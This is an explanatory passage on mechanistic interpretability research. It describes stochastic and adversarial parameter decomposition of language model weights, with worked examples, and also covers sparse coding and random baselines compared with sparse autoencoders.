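The former Apollo researchers wanted to decompose weights instead of activations, so better SAEs would not have satisfied them. Their first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), had worked only on toy models and needed careful tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced a replacement. Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on it while still at Apollo.

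Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) first reduces the memory needed. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, each the product of two vectors, instead of using components as large as the whole network. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of the matrix, so the method can still separate concepts in superposition.

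SPD also avoids having to choose how many components should be active. A small trained function predicts the causal importance of each subcomponent on each input, as a number $g$ between 0 (unnecessary) and 1 (essential). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

An essential subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while an unnecessary one gets a random strength between zero and full. The network has to produce the same output whatever the random numbers are. A further penalty pushes $g$ towards zero, so that the function marks as many subcomponents as possible as unnecessary.

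For a text about law in the triangle of Korean, law and code, the law component needs $g = 1$, but the other two can have $g = 0$. The mask can leave the Korean component at any strength without changing the output. At 30% strength, for example, its reading is −0.15 instead of −0.5, and ReLU turns either value into zero.

Removing only some of the supposedly unnecessary components catches a mistake that removing all of them at once would miss. Suppose two of these components add 5 and −5 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so the output depended on the two cancelling.

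SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that the team had used for APD, and in two harder ones that were impractical to decompose with APD. The researchers still had to group the subcomponents into larger mechanisms, which was easy only because they already knew what those mechanisms were.

### From toy models to a small language model

Random masks can miss large combined effects when there are many components. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary components each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical change is only about 0.3. Deliberately keeping all the upward shifts and removing all the downward ones would change the output by 5.

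*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for the most damaging masks during training. If a decomposition still works under the masks this search finds, there are better grounds for calling the removed parts unnecessary, although the search can't check every combination.

They used VPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which appears to be the largest model anyone has fully decomposed with this approach. Earlier work applied SPD to only one layer of GPT-2 small. The 67-million-parameter model is still about 400 times smaller than the largest Gemma 3 model for which DeepMind had released SAEs and transcoders.

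Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD's subcomponents with the latents of per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. VPD achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders with standard training. Its subcomponents were about as interpretable as the latents and showed less feature splitting. Against transcoders trained end to end on the model's output, they claim a different advantage, that VPD held up better when the evaluation differed from the training procedure.

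They also decomposed attention layers, where circuit tracing had its most obvious gap. Many of the subcomponents they found spanned several attention heads. Two of these subcomponents worked together to detect "it" followed by certain verbs such as "is". In a final experiment, they used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

This is considerable progress, since APD struggled with some toy models only a little over a year earlier. In a May 2026 forum post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says parameter decomposition is now "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models that people care about. The team also makes the stronger claim that its results cast some doubt on the faithfulness of most other methods for finding subnetworks (post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026).

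Nobody has yet decomposed a much larger model, so the claim about scale is still a forecast. The comparisons show that VPD gives a better decomposition by several sensible measures, and the hand-made edit shows that the parts can be used for something, but neither shows that VPD beats a probe or ordinary fine-tuning at a task a developer needs. The same limitation troubled SAE research in 2024. The team would presumably answer that its aim is to understand the algorithm.

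### New baselines and old tools in 2026

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes returning to sparse coding, which Bricken and colleagues rejected in 2023. Sparse coding searches for the best set of latents for each activation instead of using a fixed encoder. For the Korean text about law, sparse coding with the same three directions and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives (0.9, 0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.01 instead of the SAE's 0.25. The search takes more computation and, as Bricken and colleagues worried, a strong enough algorithm may find concepts that the language model itself can't access.

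Others are questioning SAEs by comparing them with even simpler baselines than linear probes. Korznikov and colleagues ask in the title of a February 2026 paper, cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), whether SAEs beat random baselines. If a random method scored as well as an SAE, the test wouldn't be measuring what the SAE had learned. In the image-erasure study, random combinations of latents did poorly for objects, copyrighted content and nudity, unlike the random directions in Farrell and colleagues' unlearning test on Gemma 2B.

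Developers have continued to use both SAEs and simpler tools. Goodfire announced in October 2025 that it had deployed SAE probes with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information, a concept known in advance. Goodfire was also funding parameter decomposition at the time. Anthropic's researchers had needed only a simple difference between activations to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5.
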